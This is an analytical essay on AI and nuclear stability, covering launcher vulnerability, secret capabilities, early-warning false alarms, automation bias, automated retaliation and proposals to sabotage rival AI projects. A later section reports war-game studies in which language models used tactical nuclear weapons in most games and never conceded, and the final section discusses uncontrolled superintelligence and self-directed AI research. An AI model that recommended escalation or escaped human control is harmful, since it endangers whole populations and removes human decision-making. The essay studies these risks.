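The weakest premise is that precautions do no harm, because B has to interpret what A does. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that B can find A's forces. If it can, a crisis carries a 5 percent risk of attack without precautions and a 1 percent risk with them. If it can't, the risk is 1 percent either way. Precautions then lower the overall risk from 1.4 to 1 percent. But if they also frighten B enough to add half a percentage point, the overall risk is 1.5 percent, and A would have been safer without them. If the chance that B can find A's forces were 50 percent, the same precautions would lower the overall risk from 3 to 1.5 percent, even with the added half point.

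A dispersal of launchers could easily frighten B, just as submarines leaving port would. B also sees its chance to strike them disappearing, because scattered launchers are harder to hit. Long and Green warn that better surveillance would record these movements and create a dangerous window in which American leaders might feel pressure to strike.

Peacetime caution can alarm a rival. If B funds better search methods only in case it needs them, A may wonder why B would spend so much preparing for a disarming strike it considered irrational. A then takes precautions of its own, which B sees as evidence of hostile plans.

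The advice to "assume the worst" is also unclear here, because A faces two dangers. B may be able to find A's forces, or A's precautions may scare B into attacking. Guarding against one can increase the other. The advice is better suited to buying weapons than to running a crisis. Escorts for submarines, decoys and varied patrol routes offer some protection against a secret threat, and B is unlikely to mistake them for the start of an attack.

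Analysts who overestimate how capable and secure an opponent is will have trouble understanding why it is nervous. American analysts made this mistake about the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Bernard Brodie thought Soviet secrecy was bound to give Moscow an advantage in intelligence, and many of his colleagues at RAND assumed that the Soviets had planned their air bases carefully to survive an attack. The government had better information because it had questioned more than 300,000 people who returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and it later photographed the bases from the air. By 1960 Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew about this intelligence, could write that Soviet bombers were "sitting ducks" that took six to eight hours just to load.

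### What Chinese officers and scholars have written

Governments rarely publish what they think of their own weaknesses. A partial exception is a November 2023 article by three Chinese naval officers in *Military Art*, an internal journal of the Chinese armed forces. In *Exposed Undersea*, Martinson (2025) reports their conclusion that Chinese submarines are highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance in peacetime.

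Martinson, who teaches at the US Naval War College, thinks the article deserves attention because the officers had access to classified intelligence and could write more candidly than in public. But it isn't an official assessment, and officers who want new equipment have a reason to stress the threat. Hearing a submarine in peacetime is easier than finding and sinking it during a war, when its owner can attack the sensors. The officers were writing about Chinese submarines in general, and the missile submarines could stay in defended waters near home.

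Their remedies include surveying straits and ports with sonar to find hidden American sensors, using AI to identify parts of the network, and building underwater drones to damage them. They think the network is fragile because the western Pacific is so large, and that it might stop working if enough parts failed. Surveying a strait in peacetime is fairly harmless. But if Chinese drones began to destroy American sensors in a crisis, the United States might conclude that an attack was coming, even if China only wanted to protect its submarines.

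The most recent survey covering China's nuclear forces as a whole is Saalman (2026), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Chinese official documents contain little about how AI affects nuclear weapons, so she relies heavily on academic work. The clearest statement of fear comes from a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University. They argued that AI is dangerous if it makes a country's retaliation less credible, even if the country can still retaliate. They wrote that AI-enabled reconnaissance had made China and Russia more worried that the United States would track their mobile launchers.

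Chen and Zhu suggested attacking the enemy's sensors, using AI to mislead its software, or deceiving the enemy in other ways, but they recognized that such measures could make misjudgements and accidental escalation more likely. They also thought that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more reliable information about each other, and that a country could compensate by strengthening its missile silos.

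Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes a continuing debate among Chinese experts over whether conventional weapons that use AI endanger China's nuclear forces, and over how well remote sensing works underwater. It also describes China as developing early warning to enable launch on warning. A November 2025 Chinese government paper, which Saalman quotes, lists early warning and rapid response among the abilities China wants for its nuclear forces.

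These policies fit a government that fears for its weapons, but they don't show whether the fear is justified, because the government would behave the same way if the vulnerability were imagined. Saalman adds that Chinese scholars draw on Western writing about AI and nuclear weapons. Some of their fears may therefore come from American claims about American technology, in which case Americans can't treat those fears as independent evidence for the claims.

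American writers disagree as well. Gottemoeller argues that ubiquitous sensors combined with large-scale data analysis are making even submarines and mobile missiles vulnerable, while Stefanick and Sanchez think submarines will stay hard to find. Some public information has also disappeared. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook notes that the end of New START removed the treaty declarations outside researchers had used to count deployed American and Russian weapons. Without them, researchers have less to set against exaggerated claims about the size of a rival's force, though the declarations didn't show who could find a submarine.

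### When states reveal a secret capability

A government could correct some of its rival's mistakes by telling the truth, but some capabilities stop working once the rival understands them. Green and Long call these "clandestine capabilities". Unlike a new tank, which still works after the enemy learns about it, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may fail as soon as the enemy repairs the flaw.

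Keeping a capability secret can prevent a settlement. In the earlier example of two evenly matched countries dividing something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, so both preferred any split that gave A between 40 and 60 to war. Now suppose that A has a secret capability that gives it a 75 percent chance of winning. A won't accept less than 65, but B still thinks the chances are even and won't concede more than 60, so no split is acceptable to both. If B believed A's real chances, it would concede up to 85.

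If A only announces a capability, B may not be convinced, because B would expect A to exaggerate. Demonstrating the capability would convince B but could help B find a countermeasure. Much of the earlier work concluded that states therefore have little reason to reveal such capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) qualifies this conclusion for long peacetime competitions. Holmes writes in *Article Review 145* (2020) that a state in such a competition wants to impress allies and neutral countries as well as its rival, and that doing so can justify some loss of military advantage.

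In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long expect that a state's choice to conceal or reveal a capability will depend on whether it has another way to do the same job and whether the rival could counter the capability. Suppose a tracking method is worth 100 to its owner, and revealing it carries an 80 percent chance that the rival will defeat it. If the owner has no substitute, the expected loss is 80. If another method could replace three-quarters of its value, the expected loss falls to 20, and a modest political gain would justify revealing it.

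Their earlier article gives examples from the 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING that could interfere with Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. The Americans kept the programme secret because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio messages after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it slow and expensive to change their procedures.

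A state can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but fed them false information about the technology. As of 1988, the CIA had seen no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. This may show that the deception worked, or only that stealth was hard to counter.

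The theory fits these cases, but the choice of cases favours it. Historians can study a secret only after someone has revealed it, so they can't say how many others remain hidden. Revealing a technology may also help other countries copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) responded to the theory by debating this problem in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*.

Secrecy can also hurt the side that keeps it. Holmes points out that a force may use a weapon badly if it has never practised with it under realistic conditions. Even in classified war games, many players aren't cleared to know about the most secret programmes, and the organisers ask them to trust that the programmes work. One American war-gamer called this "magic pixie dust". Leaders who learn about a system this way may expect too much or too little of it.

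### Showing what AI can find

AI that searches sensor data is hard to demonstrate without revealing its weaknesses. Suppose B wants to prove that it can find A's mobile launchers, so it shows A a map with the correct positions of 40 of the 100 launchers on a certain day. A checks its records and finds that all 40 had used their radios that morning, while most of the other 60 had stayed silent. A now knows to hide its launchers' radio signals, and that B missed the other 60 unless it left some off the map on purpose.

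Launcher crews can quickly deny B a clue by keeping radio silence or covering their vehicles. Green and Long's account therefore predicts that B will normally conceal a program that depends on one such clue. A submarine fleet takes longer to adapt, though its next class could be quieter, as later Soviet classes were.

Software can also make it less risky for a state to reveal its capabilities. If B's program combines radio signals, radar images and the traces that vehicles leave on the ground, losing one of these clues may matter little. B may also be able to retrain the program on new data faster than a navy can build a quieter submarine. So a state with many kinds of sensors can safely reveal more than a state that relies on one very good detection method.

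A also has trouble testing its countermeasures, because it can cover its launchers but can't see whether B's program still finds them. If A stole a copy of the program, it could try different kinds of camouflage against it until one worked. B therefore has more reason to protect the program than a list of what the program has found.

B could show A the correct positions of A's launchers but lie about how it found them, a method that seems to have worked with stealth. If A believed that satellites had found the launchers when B had really used their radio signals, A might spend heavily on camouflage nets and keep using its radios. A would know it was vulnerable but choose the wrong remedy, and could come to feel safe while B was still tracking it.

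### Bluffing

B might also claim that it can find A's forces when it can't. If A believes the claim, it may keep its submarines close to port, spend money on useless defences or make concessions in a crisis. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can reveal just enough about a capability to make competitors pay for countermeasures to something they only partly understand. His advice concerns real programmes, but a state could use the same method with an invented one.

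A state can easily claim a capability it lacks, so its rival has reason to doubt the claim. If states with the capability and states without it are equally likely to claim it, the claim should not change the rival's estimate. Published research can have a similar effect to such a claim, even when no one intends to bluff. For example, a Chinese team reported that submarines had a 5 percent chance of escaping its simulated search.

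To be convincing, B would have to offer evidence that a bluffer normally couldn't. It might learn from a spy where one of A's submarines had been on a particular night, then tell A the position and credit AI. A would have to decide whether one correct position came from a spy, luck or a system that could find the whole fleet. A could test the claim by sending a submarine on an unusual route and asking B to locate it, but B could refuse, saying that it was protecting its methods.

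If B falsely convinces A that it can find A's weapons, the bluff is dangerous because it frightens A without protecting B. A would think that B could now strike first and suffer little retaliation, so it would expect an attack sooner and might fire early. But B still can't find the weapons, so it would suffer as much retaliation as before. If A responds by building more missiles, B will face more of them than if it had kept quiet.

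If A discovers that B bluffed, it will give less weight to B's later claims, including true ones. If B later developed a real method and wanted to reveal it to deter an attack, it would have to disclose more of the method to be believed.

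## Attack warning, false alarms and automated response

A government that plans to launch on warning depends on a system to recognise a real attack within minutes without mistaking something harmless for one.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars detect missiles as they come over the horizon. Sunlight, a space launch or a faulty component can produce similar readings, so designers have to set a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold misses fewer attacks but causes more false alarms.

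Suppose a system detects 99 percent of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, or about one every 27 years. If an attack comes on only one day in a million, a million days will produce, on average, about 100 false alarms and one correct one, so an alarm is right about 1 percent of the time. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 a day, a million such days would produce about 990 correct alarms and still about 100 false ones, so an alarm would be right about 91 percent of the time.

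Moving the threshold changes both figures:

| Threshold | Attacks detected | One false alarm every | Alarms that are right, calm | Alarms that are right, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 274 years | 8% | 99% |
| Middle | 99% | 27 years | 1% | 91% |
| Low | 99.9% | 2.7 years | 0.1% | 50% |

Improving a sensor's detection rate from 99 to 100 percent would barely raise the probability that an alarm is real. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would help much more, increasing that probability in calm periods from 1 to 9 percent in the middle row.

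The sensors in the example work the same way in a calm as in a crisis. The only change is in the estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm, which leaders have to judge from intelligence, the rival's behaviour and their own fears because no sensor measures it. If they put it at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 1 million, they will think an alarm is 91 percent likely to be right when the true figure is 1 percent. A crisis may also cause more false alarms, because both sides fly more aircraft, move more missiles and jam more signals. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 91 percent figure would fall to 50 percent.

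The Soviet Union tried to calculate the risk of an American first strike with a computer program called VRYAN. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness, which biased its results. The biased results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer.

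### The alarm of September 1983

About six weeks before that exercise, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a malfunction. The decision was hard because Soviet air defences had shot down the Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and the risk of war seemed unusually high.

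Petrov later said that the system had shown only five missiles, and that he thought the United States would start a war with far more. Radar operators had seen no missiles. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds resembled rocket engines in the satellite data.

Suppose the alarm alone had put the probability of an attack at 91 percent, as in the crisis example. If a fault is 50 times more likely than a real attack to produce a report of just five missiles, the probability falls to about 17 percent. The system had already counted the missiles, but Petrov interpreted that count using his belief about how a nuclear war would begin.

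It is harder to say what he prevented. Schwartz and Horowitz write that a report of an attack could have led Soviet leaders to order retaliation at once. But other officers and the leaders would have had to believe the report, and they might have doubted it as he did.

### What AI might have changed

AI could have helped most by combining satellite and radar data before anyone saw an alarm. If two sensors each have a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of a false alarm, and the causes are independent, both will give false alarms on the same day only about once in 100 million days. If a system required both sensors to detect an attack, about 99 percent of its alarms would be real even in a calm period, though it would miss about 2 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent. But if one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, only about 49 percent of the system's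 alarms would be real. The software that combines the data could itself be such a cause. Waiting for both sensors also leaves less time to respond, because radar can detect a missile only some minutes after a satellite can detect its launch.

Developers would have had to train the software on simulated attacks because there had been no real ones. A program trained on simulations of huge attacks might have dismissed five missiles, as Petrov did. One trained to recognise the flash of a launch might have had no training examples of sunlight at that angle, and could have confirmed the false alarm with high confidence. Engineers would also have found the mistake harder to predict, because they can't inspect what a program has learned from data as easily as they can a list of fixed rules.

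An enemy could exploit the software's weaknesses by feeding the sensors false signals, hiding a real attack, or tampering with the training data years in advance. A third country or a terrorist group might fake an attack to start a war between two others. Disconnecting the system from the internet is not a complete defence, because the Stuxnet attack damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant's control computers were offline.

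The officer on watch might also have behaved differently. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much and stop looking for its mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The people without the aid did better. Those who had it missed events it didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

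Horowitz gives two real cases. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries trusted a system that had misidentified friendly aircraft, and shot them down. The 2009 Air France crash is a less clear example because the autopilot had switched itself off before the pilots lost control.

Automation bias can cancel out an improvement in warning software. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of a false alarm and an officer catches nine false alarms in ten, so one goes up the chain of command every 100,000 days on average. New software makes false alarms five times rarer, but the officer comes to trust it and catches only half of them. One false alarm still gets through every 100,000 days. If the officer stopped checking altogether, one would get through every 50,000 days, twice as often as before the upgrade.

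### Why exposed forces shorten the wait

How sure a government needs to be before it fires depends on what it would lose by waiting. Suppose it puts the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake at 100. Waiting through a real attack also has a cost, because the government loses weapons it could have fired. Call this cost L, and let P be the probability that the alarm is right. Firing at once is the better choice if

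P × L > (1 − P) × 100.

If most of the government's forces would survive, L might be 5, and the government should fire only if it is more than 95 percent sure. If none would survive, L might be 100, and it should fire if it is more than 50 percent sure. If an alarm is 91 percent likely to be right, the government should wait in the first case and fire in the second. This calculation assumes that retaliation is still worth something after deterrence has failed, which some leaders might doubt.

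Better warning software can therefore make a careful government more likely to fire by mistake. If false alarms in the crisis became ten times rarer, an alarm would be right 99 percent of the time, which is above even the careful government's threshold. That government would have waited through every alarm before, but it would now fire on one, and about 1 percent of those alarms would still be false. The exposed government would benefit from the same software, because it would have fired on an alarm anyway and would now see fewer false ones.

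Launch on warning also leaves people little time to think, and people in a hurry tend to rely on intuition instead of careful reasoning, which makes automation bias more likely. Some of this time pressure may come from conventional war. Horowitz expects militaries to use AI to fight faster, and a government that fears losing within hours or days may prepare its nuclear forces to launch more quickly or let lower-ranking commanders decide when to fire. If the same networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, even a purely conventional attack could put the nuclear forces at risk.

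Some experimental evidence suggests that weak command networks are dangerous. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran crisis war games with military officers, officials and academics from many countries. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the rival's nuclear command and control did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

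In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to respond to an attack, and that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. Almost no other specialist agrees. Even optimists about AI in early warning generally want a person to decide on nuclear use. Militaries also have reasons for caution, since they test important systems thoroughly and dislike giving up control of weapons.

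### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system automated only part of the decision to retaliate. Once someone had switched it on, it checked radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked the link to the leadership, and if that had failed, authority to launch passed to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. By most accounts, the system could then fire rockets that broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces.

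Researchers disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some form of it may still be active in Russia. In the version most accounts describe, a person still made the final decision, but that person was junior, had little information and had no one to consult.

Perimeter may have reduced the danger of a launch on a false alarm. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after his own death can wait for the first explosion, which is much better evidence of an attack than a satellite signal. In the formula above, the system lowers L. But it adds the risk that something other than an attack sets it off. That would require signs of an explosion as well as a dead link. The two are unlikely to coincide by chance, but a single disaster near the capital might cause both.

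The United States required a person to act earlier in the process, by activating an emergency message system that then automatically passed the launch order to commanders in the field. Neither country's system used machine learning, and there is still little public evidence of how any state is using it in nuclear command and control.

### Confidence in retaliation

The formula supports Horowitz's prediction that states confident in their second-strike capability will be more cautious about AI in nuclear systems, since a low L reduces the value of speed relative to the harm from mistakes. As evidence, he compares the United States with Russia. In 2016 the general in charge of American bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia, which has weaker conventional forces and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, has been developing the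 Poseidon torpedo, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers.

Other differences between the two countries could explain this. Horowitz himself suggests that autocratic leaders may welcome automation because they distrust their soldiers, who might refuse an order to launch. Perimeter complicates his argument further, because the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, many in hardened silos, but could still fear that an attack would kill the people who had to give the order. If Horowitz is right, the confidence that matters must include confidence in the chain of command.

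Horowitz also expects the danger to change as trust in a technology rises and falls. In the early "hype period", the main risk is automation bias. In the "trust gap" that may follow, the main risk is that people reject technology that works. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were ready. In a warning centre, a trust gap might lead an officer to ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Experience finally brings expectations into line with performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

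The danger is greatest when a military is enthusiastic enough to deploy software that is still unreliable. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tended to trust it too much, so Horowitz recommends training. He also thinks a small trust gap may be useful in a warning centre, as a safeguard against automation bias.

Nuclear warning may never reach the third stage. A pilot or a radiologist can check a program's output against the actual outcome hundreds of times. With one false alarm every 27 years and no real attacks, a warning officer may finish a career without seeing either. Exercises can provide practice, but they depend on the same assumptions about a real attack as the simulated training data.

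### Threats that a machine would carry out

A state might also automate its nuclear forces to win a dispute. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, because the leader who made it can always back down. Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window is likely to win. A computer with orders to launch might commit a state to its threat in the same way.

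Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. The scenario in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) is a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin would make the final decision, and in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

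The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, each of whom read one version. Those who read about the automated threat thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO acted, and thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely. The share who strongly opposed military action rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. Even so, 42 to 47 percent supported using force in each version.

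Some of this effect could have come from one striking sentence, which said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second experiment in February 2024, with about 1,060 people, omitted that sentence. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of parliament each read both versions in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support military action under the automated threat, though they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions and did not think an accident was significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to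 voters. In an article for War on the Rocks, they wrote that automated threats were both more credible and more effective, which blurs the difference between the public and the politicians.

A real government would have more trouble using such a threat. In the experiment, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, but in a real crisis the rival might suspect a bluff, or a hidden switch that would let the leader cancel the launch. The Soviet Union couldn't have used Perimeter this way because it kept the system secret. A believable threat would remove the option of backing down, and that option can keep a crisis stable even when striking first has advantages. The launch would also depend on the warning system, and if a fault made a flock of birds look like strike aircraft, nobody would be there to report a malfunction.

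The danger would be greater if both sides automated their responses, because each system could react to the other before anyone understood what was happening. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the bombing of a city could not be reversed.

### Simulated crises between language models

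Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach leaders. A model that tends to recommend escalation could be dangerous even without access to a weapon.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in a series of crises. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games in all. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete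 surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 percent of the games, and threats of a strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war.

Nuclear threats and strikes usually failed to make the other side retreat. Payne looked at 268 nuclear-level actions, from alerts to strikes, for which he could see the opponent's response. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them, and after 18 percent of those that reached tactical nuclear use. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing.

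These results depend heavily on the game's scoring rules. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. A model that backed down therefore lost territory, and one that used nuclear weapons could win. Some of the instructions also included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again. The 25 percent figure reflects the models' responses to these rules as well as to threats. It is weak evidence of how often real leaders would back down, and without human players in the same game, there is no way to tell whether people would have been more careful.

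Comparing different versions of the game is more informative because the scoring stayed the same. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change, and there were only a few games of each kind. Still, the results show that a military could not rely on a test in which a model behaved cautiously under one set of conditions.

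All three companies have released newer models since Payne's game, but nobody appears to have published a rerun with them. The closest comparison is the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, published in August 2026. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and later versions of Claude and Gemini, on 151 scenarios. Each model answered every variation of a scenario five times. The questions were multiple choice and used real countries instead of invented ones, and there was no opponent or score.

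In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Nuclear use was rare in the benchmark. Gemini chose it most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. In Payne's games, at least 268 of roughly 658 choices, or 41 percent, were at the nuclear level, but his count also included alerts and other signals.

Part of the gap between 1.9 and 95 percent comes from the length of the games. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices. If the choices were independent, a player with a 1.9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at each one would use them at least once in about 45 percent of games that long. The rest could come from the scoring, the opponent, the deadlines or the models, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say which.

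Wording also affected the models' answers in the benchmark. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the question also included a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Seven of the eight chose them most often when advising North Korea. All five runs of a question produced the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, so an official who asked once could easily get advice that the next run would contradict.

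## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI development

A state that fears its rival's growing lead in AI has a motive for preventive war, but it could instead attack only the AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence based on this possibility. They expect each great power to hold back from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after "mutual assured destruction" in nuclear deterrence.

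### The proposal

The proposal to threaten sabotage is a response to the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might escape nuclear retaliation. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. The threat is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors.

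A threatened state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a model. It could then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to limit the danger by discussing in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, and by building data centres away from cities.

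In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney found it unclear whether the proposal was a prediction or a recommendation. A reply posted under the article, apparently by one of the proposal's authors, says it is both: large AI projects are easy to sabotage today, and states should try to keep them that way.

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI development can deter only if a state can detect the rival's project in time, tell it apart from ordinary AI work and delay it long enough to matter. The rival also has to believe the threat, and the sabotage must not start a larger war.

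### Seeing the project in time

States can watch for large chip purchases and data centre construction. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that these signs may be misleading, because progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. R1 surprised senior American officials, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

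Arnold adds that a dozen or more American laboratories are working on advanced models, many at several sites, so a foreign intelligence service has many places to monitor. Spying can also raise tensions by itself, since an agent checking a laboratory's progress could equally be stealing its methods.

Whether a state can act in time depends on how fast a recursion would go. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that most projections give months to years. Suppose an intelligence service needs two months to notice and confirm a recursion, and its government needs another month to decide and act. The state could then attack nine months before the end of a year-long recursion, but a three-week recursion would finish before the service had confirmed it.

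Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility would push states towards mistaken attacks in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a state that has publicly promised to attack certain projects has more to lose by waiting when the evidence is unclear. If its suspicions turn out to be correct, its threat will look empty because it didn't act.

### Telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one

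Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is about to pull ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has 40 large AI projects, one of which is dangerous. If an intelligence service recognises a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and mistakes a harmless one for dangerous 5 percent of the time, it will wrongly flag about two projects on average, and about two-thirds of the projects it flags will be harmless.

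A deeper problem, according to Wildeford and Delaney, is that a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a clear enough line. But research could speed up greatly before a project reaches that line. If AI did half of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work would go twice as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. A state that waited for full autonomy could therefore act very late, while one that drew the line at 50 percent might have to threaten many ordinary companies.

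Hendrycks and Khoja do not think that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. But a cyberattack that blacked out a country would be visible, whereas even most of a company's staff might not notice a gradual shift of its research from people to software.

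They add that early, mild sabotage can itself serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. A spoiled training run delays the project either way, but it can't serve as a warning if the rival blames a software bug or the wrong country.

### How much delay sabotage would buy

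Hendrycks and Khoja think leading AI projects are easy to disrupt. These projects depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Michael Mazarr of RAND disagrees, writing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the rival could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere.

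Sabotage could cause a long delay even if some of the rival's computing power survived. Suppose a rival's training run has six months to go and is spread equally over ten sites. The saboteur finds eight of them and disables 90 percent of the computing power there, or 72 percent of the total. If the remaining 28 percent can still work together, the run will take about 21 more months. A nuclear first strike that left 28 percent of the rival's weapons intact would be a disaster for the attacker, but sabotage with the same survival rate would delay the training run by more than a year.

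If the saboteur finds only four sites, the run takes a little over nine months, a delay of only about three. If the saboteur hits eight sites but the rival restores all the lost computing power after six months, the delay is only about four months, and the saboteur has to attack again.

A better algorithm is much harder to stop. If the rival finds a method that needs a tenth of the computing power, the surviving 28 percent can finish the run in about two months, sooner than all ten sites would have with the old method. Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy the method, because researchers can remember and copy it. The smaller run is also harder to detect because it needs fewer chips and less electricity.

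The threatened state could try to steal the method or the finished model. The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft is also realistic. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level computer-security scale, and only the top level can stop a determined effort by a well-resourced state. But theft helps only if the danger is domination by the rival. If the danger is that nobody can control the system, a second copy in another country increases it.

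If AI development comes to need fewer large data centres, the original proposal would rely on AI-assisted verification. Arnold objects that the tools for this don't exist yet and may arrive too late. The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states might agree to keep their computing power concentrated anyway, which would require them to give up the protection of dispersing it.

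Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that sabotage could slow AI for a while but probably not halt it, since algorithms and chips would keep improving. This is not far from the position of Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope that MAIM will hold for "some years", until states can move to a system with better verification.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Even a rival that expects sabotage may continue its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which points out that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged, because it ends up without the project either way.

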